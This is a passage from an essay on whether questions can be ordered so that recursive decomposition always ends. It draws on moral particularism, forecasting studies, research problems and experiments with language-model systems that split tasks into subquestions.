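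Some reasons may not change at all. *Ethics without reasons?* argues that Dancy's examples don't involve ultimate reasons, and that it is hard to see how the suffering of a non-rational being could ever fail to count against an act that causes it. If so, a copy who learns that an act would hurt a dog can safely report that the dog's pain counts against the act, whatever else is true.

The fourth premise also doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, because context is only one measure of size. "Given everything about this situation, does the promise count?" has as much context as the original question but is about one feature instead of all of them, so we could order questions by how many features they cover. This wouldn't help if the force of the promise and the force of the threat depended on each other, since both questions would be the same size. The decomposer would also still have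 to combine the answers, which was the hard part of Ross's theory too.

Some particularists, the philosophers who share Dancy's doubts about principles, compare moral knowledge to perception. On their view, a wise person simply sees that you should help the stranger. The question of whether to help would then be primitive, and neither argument would apply to it. But the question also wouldn't need to be decomposed, and perception offers little help with a transport plan too large for anyone to take in at once.

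### Whether an order is impossible or only unknown

In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) points out that suspecting there are no moral principles is very different from establishing that there can't be any. The same is true of orders on ethical questions. We can say without proof that the known orders fail on the question about time preferences, but proving that no order could work would require showing that every helpful way of breaking down such questions leads to a loop or an endless chain.

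Neither argument shows this. The argument from reflective equilibrium assumes that no useful moral question has a direct answer, which foundationalists deny. It also draws a conclusion about what a person must ask from a premise about what justifies a belief. A judgement about the stranger might be justified by everything else you believe, and you could still reach it in a fixed number of rounds. Holism is only the claim that any reason *could* change its force in some possible situation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some reasons could still have the same force in every actual case. The changes could also follow a pattern that a finite set of rules could describe, although Dancy thinks such rules would be "cosmic accidents".

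Any fixed decomposer that always stops has a well-founded order on its questions, including a person who reliably reaches a verdict about promises and strangers by such a method. An impossibility proof would therefore have to concern the other requirements. It could show, for example, that nobody could check the order in advance without excluding the subquestions that help most.

Berker's main argument suggests that radical particularism would cause a more basic problem for decomposers. Particularists hold that no finite rule specifies which features give us reasons, and that none specifies how those reasons combine into a verdict. Berker argues that if both claims are true, we no longer know what it means to say that something "counts in favour" of an act. A decomposer could then ask whether the promise counts in favour of meeting your friend, get the answer "yes", and not know how to use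 it.

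## Forecasting and research questions that keep dividing

Forecasts are hard to order because you can always divide them further, whereas the difficulty with ethical questions is that they can depend on one another in a circle.

### Splitting a forecast by conditions

Suppose a city wants to know whether its new tram line will open by the end of 2030. Call this event A. A decomposer might start by asking whether the city will get a loan next year, which we can call B. Then

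P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

where P(A|B) is the probability of A if B happens. If the loan has a 60 per cent chance, and the line has a 70 per cent chance of opening on time with the loan and 10 per cent without it, then P(A) is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 46 per cent.

Combining the answers takes one line of arithmetic, but the formula is true for any B, so it can't be used to choose B. It also applies to P(A|B). Suppose that, with the loan, the main contractor has a 10 per cent chance of going bankrupt. If the line has a 25 per cent chance of opening on time after a bankruptcy and a 75 per cent chance otherwise, we get 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9, which is 70 per cent again. The decomposer could then ask about an election, then a strike. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and covering them all takes 2,047 probabilities.

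If somebody fixes the list of ten conditions in advance, the number still to settle is a good rank, like the number of guests still to fix in the dinner problem. But settling all ten still leaves the question open. A logical formula with no variables left is true or false, while a forecaster who has assumed a loan, a bankruptcy and eight other things still has to judge whether the tram line will open on time. That may be harder than the original question, because few past cases match the conditions. The forecaster can look up how many of the last 40 tram lines opened on time, but perhaps only two of them lost a contractor, and none met all ten conditions.

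We could instead order forecasts by the length of time they cover. A four-year forecast splits into one question about the state of the project in two years and another about whether the line will open given that state. Each covers two years, and if no period can be shorter than a day, the splitting must end. Weather forecasters use computer models in a similar way. The models describe the atmosphere as a grid of numbers, calculate how it will change over the next few minutes, and repeat this until they reach next week. This works because physics tells us how to calculate each small step, and the numbers contain nearly all the information needed for the next one. Nobody knows how to describe the state of a tram project that fully, and a statement like "the city got the loan" captures only a little of it.

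### What people gain from splitting an estimate

Most experiments on splitting estimates have used quantities instead of events. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people about ten quantities. Some estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated several numbers that multiply together to give it. The table shows the typical error for five of the ten, where 2 means an estimate was twice or half the true value.

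| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the questions improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but made them worse for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier studies, from 1975 and 1988, that had recommended splitting more generally. They found large gains for nine problems with huge, uncertain answers and no overall gain for the other six.

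Their explanation is that people have little feel for enormous numbers, so splitting helps if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. For the Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Errors in the parts also multiply. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest first testing a split on a small group, to see whether people disagree less about the parts than about the whole. This is sensible for an important estimate, but it doesn't meet the requirement for ordering questions, because people have to answer the questions before anyone can check the order.

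A forecaster who splits up an event can also leave something out. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into categories. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel and the ignition, plus one for all other problems. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people were "quite insensitive" to missing branches. If you delete the ignition branch, people should move its share of the probability to "all other problems", but they mostly don't. People also thought a branch was more important when they saw it split into two.

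Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained effects like the second one in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability is its share of the total:

P = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Listing the ways an event could happen, called unpacking, tends to increase its support. Suppose "the line opens late" has support 4 and "the line opens on time" has support 6, so the judged chance of a late opening is 40 per cent. If the first description becomes "the line opens late because of money, a strike, engineering trouble or anything else", the four parts might have supports of 2, 1, 2 and 1. These add up to 6, so the judged chance rises to 50 per cent, although the event is the same.

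Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of them divided 100 per cent between two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 per cent on average. The other half were given three more named diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together received 69 per cent, though they cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" did for the first group.

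In a second test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent. Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the answers add up to 164 per cent. This test resembles HCH, where each copy sees only its own subquestion. A decomposer who received all four answers could scale them down to total 100 per cent, but one who received only the last would have no evidence that it was too high.

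Redelmeier and colleagues still recommend unpacking to doctors, to help them remember illnesses they might otherwise overlook. But they also compare judged probability to the measured length of a coastline, which grows as the map becomes more detailed. A forecaster who keeps splitting a question may therefore keep getting different answers, with no guarantee that they will converge.

### Choosing what to ask

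A forecaster can look for the few conditions that matter most instead of covering every one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried this at the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees* (2024), using the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and related risks, and asked each which events would change their forecast, usually at three dates along the way. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

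The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively. The forecasters' answers implied that learning the outcome would remove 6.3 per cent of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Interviewing experts therefore seems a good way to find subquestions, though with only eight forecasters the exact figures are unreliable. But even the best question leaves almost 94 per cent of the uncertainty, and these trees end only because the researchers limited the number of events and dates. Combining four of the questions gave 16 scenarios to judge.

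Language models have had mixed results with splitting. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with various added instructions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Instructions to split up the event, split up the time period or build the answer from rough estimates changed the score by less than 0.01, which was not statistically significant. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.03.

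Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had better results when a model also researched the subquestions. For each of 500 questions, a model wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched each one on the web and forecast its answer. Gemini 3 Pro then answered the original question. With the subquestions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it improved in 94.4 per cent of random resamples of the questions. But these forecasts used more research, some of it two days newer, so the test can't show that splitting itself helped. The system also capped the number of subquestions. *ForecastCompass* (2026) similarly tells its model to name at most five factors.

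If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, splitting a question without learning anything new gives the same answer as asking it directly. *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested this on seven models. Each model read some short records, such as a news source's past reports. In separate conversations, it gave the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it wasn't. The last three probabilities combine into a second estimate of the claim's probability. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, this estimate differed from the direct answer by less than 2 percentage points on average. The others were less consistent, and whether splitting helped depended on the model. Where the two answers clearly disagreed, the combined estimate was usually closer to the truth for Gemini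 3.8 Flash, but further from it on average for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Stopping when the forecast barely moves

A forecaster could stop splitting once another split would barely change the forecast. In the tram example, raising the chance of an on-time opening after a bankruptcy from 25 to 35 per cent raises the overall forecast only from 46 to 46.6 per cent, so that branch isn't worth dividing further. The rule also limits how many questions one forecaster asks. A yes-or-no question has at most 1 bit of entropy, so a forecaster who asks only questions expected to remove at least 0.05 bits each will ask at most 20 on average.

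The rule assumes that the branches you ignore have little combined effect. If ten conditions are independent and each has even odds, each of the 1,024 combinations has a probability of about 0.1 per cent and can move the forecast by no more than 0.1 percentage points, but together they make up the whole forecast.

It also assumes that if asking one question doesn't help, asking more won't either. Suppose the line can open only if the city and the railway company choose the same route. There are two routes, and each party is equally likely to choose either, whatever the other does. Learning the city's choice leaves the chance of a match at 50 per cent, so the question looks useless. But if you learn both choices, you know whether they match.

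Finally, before making a split, the forecaster must know how much it would change the forecast. Some models seem to be bad at this. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a small model make nine separate forecasts of each of 59 college basketball games. They compared every pair of forecasts to find what they call cruxes, the factual questions on which the two disagreed and which could have changed the result. They also gave the model all the scouting reports behind the forecasts and asked it to predict the cruxes.

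For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive. One actual disagreement was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. After the researchers grouped similar questions, only 13 per cent of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random. The number of distinct cruxes kept growing, from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine. The study didn't weight cruxes by how much they would move the forecast, so some of those the model missed may hardly matter.

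*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the answers to subquestions moved prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. For each of 293 market questions, eight models each proposed a subquestion that should be settled within a given 30-day period, and the study compared the market price before and after the answer came out. According to Reber and colleagues, the best model scored 0.016 bits on average, equivalent to a market moving from 50 to about 57 per cent. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007. The low scores partly reflect the task, since few months contain a decisive event. More capable models did score higher, and stronger ones have since come out. But with a threshold of 0.05 bits, a typical subquestion from even the best model tested would not have been worth asking.

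### Problems that change as you work on them

A further difficulty in research is that the questions worth asking often depend on answers nobody has yet. Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver (GPS), discussed problems like this in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Roughly, a problem is well structured if there is a definite test for a solution, a way to represent every state the solver might need to consider, and a practical limit on the computation required. An ill-structured problem fails at least one of these conditions.

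Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client's wishes don't determine what counts as a good house, and nobody could list all the possible designs. The architect still makes progress by dividing the house into a floor plan and a structure, then dividing the structure into parts such as the roof and the plumbing, until each piece is a fairly well-structured problem. But working on the design also brings new requirements to mind, and a later decision can undo an earlier one, so the list of things to settle can grow even as the pieces get smaller.

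Scientific research can also keep raising new subquestions. In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to find out why their radio antenna in New Jersey picked up more noise than it should. They could immediately list some subquestions, such as whether the noise came from the atmosphere, New York City or the joints in the antenna. It turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists then had to explain why this radiation has almost the same temperature in every direction. Nobody could have listed that question in 1963, because nobody yet knew that the radiation existed.

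Penzias and Wilson didn't need to answer it to explain their noise, so it is a follow-up question, not a subquestion. A narrow question can be settled even when its answer raises new ones. A broad question, such as how the universe began, includes all the follow-ups. We could try to allow for these follow-ups by using ordinals as ranks. If we knew there would be at most one surprise, followed by some finite number of steps, a rank of ω plus the number of planned steps would be high enough. Two surprises would need ω·2 plus the planned steps. But researchers rarely know how many surprises to expect.

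Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a stronger claim about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that "wicked" problems, such as poverty and street crime, have no stopping rule. To understand poverty, you may need to ask about low incomes, then about the economy and people's skills, then about schools. Each cause has causes of its own, and nothing in the problem determines when you have gone back far enough, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

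This describes well what happens to the child who keeps asking why, but it doesn't apply to all research. Rittel and Webber contrast wicked problems with solving an equation or analysing a chemical compound, where you can tell when you have finished. They also argue from examples, so they don't prove that no order could work. A city studying poverty can finish answering which of three training schemes raised incomes most, though that question leaves out most of the problem.

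### A five-page answer to an old problem

Nobody may know how hard a question is, even when there is a definite test for an answer. The invariant subspace problem is a recent example. A linear operator transforms a space in a way that respects addition and scaling, as a rotation does. An invariant subspace is a part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. When a globe turns, for example, its axis stays in place. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. A closed subspace contains its own limits.

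In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace on other infinite-dimensional Banach spaces, but the question remained open for Hilbert spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled it on 2 December 2026 with a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. An internal model had constructed an operator with no such subspace on a Hilbert space, so the answer is no for Hilbert spaces too. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

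Mathematicians had divided the problem by asking about one class of operators at a time. In 1954, Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that all compact operators, which can be approximated well by finite-dimensional ones, have invariant subspaces. Victor Lomonosov extended this to a much larger class in 1973. Each subquestion was smaller than the original in the sense that it covered fewer operators. But no number of positive answers could have solved the problem, because the answer for Hilbert spaces as a whole was no. The subquestion that settled it was about a single operator, and nobody knew in advance which one.

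A supervisor estimating the problem's difficulty in November would probably have looked at how long experts had failed to solve it, and would then have forbidden it as a subquestion of almost anything, even though a model was about to answer it. Decades of failure show only that the problem was hard for the people who tried, using the methods they had, so they don't reliably predict how hard it will be for a new solver. The new proof takes only five pages, but the problem may still have been hard, since a short proof can be very hard to find.

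### Research that divides well

Plenty of research divides successfully, and Simon had an explanation for this too. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and the partitions between cubicles within a room let through a lot. The cubicles in each room soon reach about the same temperature, almost independently of the other rooms. Over several days the rooms also affect each other, but to predict the temperature of one room you need only the average temperature of each of the others. Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable.

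A research question is easiest to divide when people working on one part need only a short summary of the others. Mathematical lemmas are an extreme case, because anyone can use a proved lemma without knowing its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about certain cubic equations. In 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of the part of that conjecture he needed. The proof had a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the next year, but the gap did not affect Ribet's result.

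Ordering these questions by how hard they looked would have prevented this success, because the conjecture was more general than Fermat's theorem and many mathematicians thought it was out of reach. Finished proofs make dividing a question look easier than it is, because authors leave out the lemmas that led nowhere. The lemmas in a correct proof always have a well-founded order, but researchers may not see it until they finish.

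Researchers sometimes find an order earlier. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that none could occur in such a map. Because the list was complete, each check left one fewer arrangement to deal with.

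Unlike the cases that keep dividing, these have a test for when the question is answered and a limit on how much work is left.

| Question | When you can tell that the answer is right | Limit on what is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| What will the weather be next week? | Next week | Number of time steps left |
| Are four colours enough? (given the list) | Once every case is checked | Number of arrangements left |
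| Does every such operator have an invariant subspace? | Once there is a proof | None known before the solution |
| Will the tram line open by the end of 2030? | By the end of 2030 | None, unless the forecaster sets one |
| How can a city end poverty? | No agreed test | None |

A test is enough to give a question an end, but not to show that anyone is getting closer to that end. Researchers can also discover the limit during the work rather than know it at the start. Appel and Haken kept revising their list as they found arrangements that were too hard to rule out, and finding a list that worked was a large part of solving the problem.

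## What language models do when they decompose questions recursively

Recursive question-answering systems built with language models have no well-founded order on questions, so they stop the recursion in other ways.

### What makes the recursion stop

The simplest rule for stopping is a fixed depth. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*, a programming tutorial, includes a short program that takes a question and a whole number. If the number is 2, a model writes subquestions and the program calls itself on each with the number 1. Their subquestions get 0, and the model answers those directly. The program always ends because the number falls at each level, even if the subquestions are harder than the original question or repeat it word for word.

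Qi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Socratic Questioning*, use the model's confidence to decide whether to break a question down. The model answers a question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is high, the answer stands. Otherwise the model writes subquestions, which go through the same process, and then tries the original question again with their answers as hints. Limits on depth and on the number of attempts ("turns") prevent infinite recursion.

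In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether to stop decomposing. They tell it in the prompt that it manages several workers and must either list subproblems for them or reply "This is a unit problem". The model then solves each unit problem without breaking it down.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for documents too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the document in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it, split it and send pieces to further models. The process stops when the code sets a variable called Final. A maximum depth determines whether the further models can make calls of their own.

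| System | When a branch stops | Outside limit | What gets smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's primer | The depth reaches 0 | The same | Only the depth left |
| Socratic Questioning | The model is highly confident | Depth and turns | Only the depth and turns left |
| Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies | The model calls the task a unit problem | Number of subproblems per split | The data, in some splits |
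| Recursive Language Models | The model's code sets a final answer | Depth | Usually the text |

None of the four methods checks that a subquestion is smaller than its parent. Qi and colleagues write only that subquestions should "intuitively" be simpler. The prompt that Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues use comes closer. It describes two ways to split a problem. In the first, each worker does the same task on part of the data, and the parts must be roughly equal, so each worker has less data than the parent problem. In the second, each worker does a different task on all of the data, and nothing has to shrink.

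Language models do make Hugh's mistake of passing a question on unchanged. *ReDel* (2024), which presents a toolkit for building and inspecting recursive systems, calls this undercommitment: an agent does no work and hands its whole task to a new agent, which may do the same, forming a long chain. *ReDel* also reports frequent cases of the opposite mistake, overcommitment, in which an agent attempts too much itself and fills its memory with search results.

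*LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing what agents remember, comes closest to a check on size. If an agent received its task from another agent, it must state what it will hand on and what it will keep before it can delegate. If it would keep nothing, the system refuses and tells it to do the work itself. The rule doesn't apply to the first agent, or to splits into independent parts. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in its tests and concludes that the rule is enough in practice without a limit on depth.

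The rule stops undercommitment, but it can't guarantee that the recursion ends. If agents search for a one-page proof, then a two-page proof, and so on, each agent would keep some real work, but the chain may never end. Agents also write their own descriptions of the work they keep, so an agent could claim to keep work that makes no difference.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* instead trains agents to decide when to delegate, how to word the sub-tasks and how to combine the results. Training could make bad splits rarer, but it doesn't rule them out.

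### Lists and formulas that get shorter

Much of the evidence that recursion helps comes from tasks with a built-in size. EleutherAI tried splitting up arithmetic problems with GPT-3. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues used lists of words. In their first task, Llama 3 70B had to pick out, say, the third letter of every word in a list and join the letters. They tested six list lengths, with 100 lists of each.

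They compared their method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which they repeated several times so that both methods used about the same amount of computation. When the prompt contained worked examples of other kinds of task, step-by-step reasoning did better on lists of up to 10 words, and splitting did better on lists of 20 words or more. At 90 words, splitting took about a quarter as long. The table shows the percentage of correct results for the splitting method.

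| Words in the list | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Solving a unit problem | 97 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| Merging the answers | 96 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 85 | 81 |
| Whole task | 93 | 85 | 71 | 42 | 28 | 11 |

The model did far better on the pieces than on the whole list, as we would expect when the pieces are shorter lists. This is direct evidence that these subproblems were easier than their parents. The method still failed on most of the long lists because it had to get many steps right. Suppose a 90-word list is split into eight pieces, which then take seven merges. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every piece and every merge right is 0.9<sup>8</sup> × 0.81<sup>7</sup>, or about 10 per cent.

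Examples of the same task raised the result for 90 words from 11 to 45 per cent. Those examples labelled lists of one and five names as unit problems and split lists of seven and nine, so they also showed the model roughly where to stop splitting.

In the second task, the model had to replace each word in a list with its number of letters and then reverse the result. One subproblem could use another's answer, so the model could first ask for the lengths and then for the reversed list. The prompt didn't allow a subproblem to depend on the original problem, which rules out the most obvious loop. Splitting the problem overtook step-by-step reasoning as the lists grew from five words to seven.

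Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also try to prove what it takes for splitting a problem to be worthwhile. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of splitting the problem correctly, solving each subproblem and merging the answers. They conclude that splitting can beat solving the problem whole only if the chance of splitting correctly times the chance of merging correctly is higher than the chance of solving it whole. This is right, because the chances of solving the subproblems can't be more than 1.

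Their second conclusion is that the model must be more likely to solve each subproblem whole than to solve the original whole, which would mean that every worthwhile decomposition follows the order by difficulty. But the proof only works for subproblems that the model doesn't split again. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem whole and a 30 per cent chance of solving one of its subproblems whole. If that subproblem splits into parts that the model always gets right, and nothing else goes wrong, the model will solve the original problem every time. This is like Harth's example, in which the explanation of a statement relies on a harder statement that is itself easy to explain.

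Splitting a problem into subproblems may also help a model learn. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate formulas such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model could see the whole calculation so far, while the other saw only the current subproblem and the answers to any subproblems it had asked for.

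On formulas like those in training, both models were nearly perfect once they had enough examples. But when the record was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, the model that saw only the subproblem got 99.6 per cent right and the other model got 14.2 per cent. Beyond five times that length, the first model got 76 per cent and the second got 10 per cent, which is what you would expect from guessing a digit.

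The model given the full record had learned shortcuts. In one test, the researchers arranged the training formulas so that the answer to an early subproblem always equalled the final answer, then tested both models on formulas where this no longer held. The model with the full record gave the early answer 93 per cent of the time and was right 7 per cent of the time, while the other model was right 87 per cent of the time.

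These models trained on correct splits, so they didn't have to work out how to split problems themselves. The recursion also had a rank, a quantity that gets smaller with each call. For example, one function adds up the numbers from n down to 1 by calling itself with n − 1, and stops when n is below 1. Yang and colleagues guarantee success only on familiar subproblems in new contexts, not on new kinds of subproblems.

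### Long documents

Zhang and colleagues tested recursion on more realistic material, though most of their tasks still come with a text that the model can split. One task requires the model to find an answer that depends on several of 1,000 documents. Another, called OOLONG, requires it to classify almost every line of a long text and compare the totals. OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version, requires it to consider almost every pair of lines. The table gives scores out of 100 for different maximum recursion depths. At depth 0, the model can write code to search the text but can't call other models.

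| Model and task | Plain model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, questions about code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| GPT-5, 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 20 | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 1,000 documents | 0 | 46 | 45 | 68 | 69 |
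| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36 | 44 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0 | 17 | 23 | 19 | 21 |

Most of the improvement on the first two tasks comes from letting the model search the text with code, which involves no recursion. Recursion matters more on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where the model has to understand each line and can't just search for keywords. GPT-5 keeps improving on OOLONG-Pairs as recursion gets deeper, but Qwen3-Coder often gets worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's coding errors, which multiply when the models it calls also write code.

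In early trials, Qwen3-Coder sent almost everything to another model and made thousands of calls for basic tasks, until the researchers added a warning to the prompt. A depth limit doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit the number of calls at each level. A model can also stop too early, for example by submitting its plan as its final answer.

Telling a model how to split a problem can help more than just letting it recurse. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 39 per cent by itself and 51 per cent with one level of recursion, but recursion lowered its score from 26 to 6 per cent in maths and from 40 to 11 in computer science. With added hints about how to decompose the problems, it beat its unaided score in all five subjects and reached 66 per cent overall.

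*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) repeated part of this work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Without recursion, both models scored perfectly on the easier task, finding a phrase hidden in a long text. With recursion, DeepSeek's score fell to 85 per cent at depth 1 and 70 at depth 2, while its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345. On OOLONG, Kimi's score fell from 87 per cent without recursion to 60 at depth 1 and 55 at depth 2. DeepSeek's rose from 0 to 42 per cent at depth 1, then fell to 34 at depth 2.

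Wang concludes that recursion to depth 2 makes models "overthink". In one OOLONG question at depth 2, DeepSeek had to decide whether one label was more or less common than another. It spent 741 seconds writing out every step and making new calls to recheck answers it already had. The depth limit worked, since no chain went past the second level, but the system didn't limit how often the model could check the same thing.

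The results at depth 2 are weaker than they look. Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's fall from 85 to 70 per cent is a difference of three questions and could easily be chance. DeepSeek initially scored 0 on OOLONG because it gave correct answers in long explanations instead of the required format, so its rise to 42 per cent doesn't show that recursion improved its reasoning. GPT-5's gains at depths 2 and 3 suggest that the damage from deeper recursion depends on the model. The much stronger models released since then may handle it better.

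### When a subquestion loses its context

Open-ended questions don't come with a list or text to split. Qi and colleagues tested their method on exam questions in maths, physics, chemistry and logic, using an early version of ChatGPT. On 300 competition maths problems, ChatGPT got 7 per cent right by answering directly and 12 per cent with up to three turns of subquestions. On 300 logic questions, its score rose from 55 to 59 per cent with two turns. GPT-4's chemistry score also rose, from 80 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 86 per cent with their method.

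Asking more questions directly about the original maths problem improved accuracy, but allowing deeper levels of subquestions reduced it. One physics question shows how this can happen. When a spinning system contracts without any outside twisting force, it spins faster. What happens to its angular momentum? The right answer is that it stays the same, as when a skater pulls in their arms.

At first, the model generated the subquestion of what affects the speed of a spinning system, and gave the useful answer "conservation of angular momentum". With more depth, it generated a further subquestion about how speed and angular momentum are related, and answered that they are directly proportional. That is true of an object with a fixed shape, but this one is contracting. The model then used the second answer to revise its earlier answer, and concluded that the angular momentum increases.

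The deeper subquestion was shorter and probably easier than the original, so an order by length or difficulty would have allowed it, and the recursion stopped as it should. The mistake came from leaving out a condition the answer needed. In an extreme case Wang saw, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

Hiding the rest of the problem can help or hurt. In the formulas that Yang and colleagues used, each subproblem contains everything its answer depends on, so hiding the rest removes only distractions. In the physics question, hiding the parent question also removes a fact the subquestion needs, that the system was contracting.

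In 2020, Ought had found something similar with people. Its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, then showed each participant a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. This exposed some false claims, because their arguments contained implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

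Answering subquestions separately can make a model's written reasoning more useful to someone checking it. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method in which a model answers each subquestion in a separate conversation. The separate method was somewhat less accurate, but its final answers depended more on the reasoning the model had written down.

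The model's confidence is also an unreliable reason to stop. Qi and colleagues note that ChatGPT rarely asked subquestions because it was overconfident. In another case, it continued for too long. When asked whether sound travels faster on a hot or a cold day, it had the right answer after two turns, but only with medium confidence, so it took a third turn, collected more facts about humidity and density, and changed its answer to "none of these".

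None of this directly measures whether the subquestions of an open-ended question are easier than their parents. Researchers could test this by having a model answer each subquestion and its parent separately, without further splitting, and comparing its accuracy on the two. They would also need to check whether the subquestion still covers information needed to answer the parent.

### How finely to split a claim

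Fact-checking is a middle case because the text is ordinary language, but the number of facts in it gives a rough size. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues proposed scoring a long answer by breaking it into "atomic facts" and counting how many a reliable source supports. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" contains three. "Which of these facts are true?" splits into three yes-or-no questions, just as the question about who came to the party splits into yes-or-no questions, so it also fits the order by question entailment.

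Splitting stops at single facts, but it is not always clear what counts as one. "Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" could become "Curie was a woman" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize", but both would still be true if she had been the second. To keep the meaning, you have to stop splitting earlier or add the claim that no woman had won before her. Checking that claim may take more research than checking the other two together.

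More pieces also mean more chances to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true facts, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one fact in a paragraph of ten true ones about 40 per cent of the time. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Qisheng Hu and colleagues found this kind of trade-off. Smaller claims can be easier to check, but splitting adds errors, which helps to explain why some earlier studies found that splitting helped and others found that it did harm.

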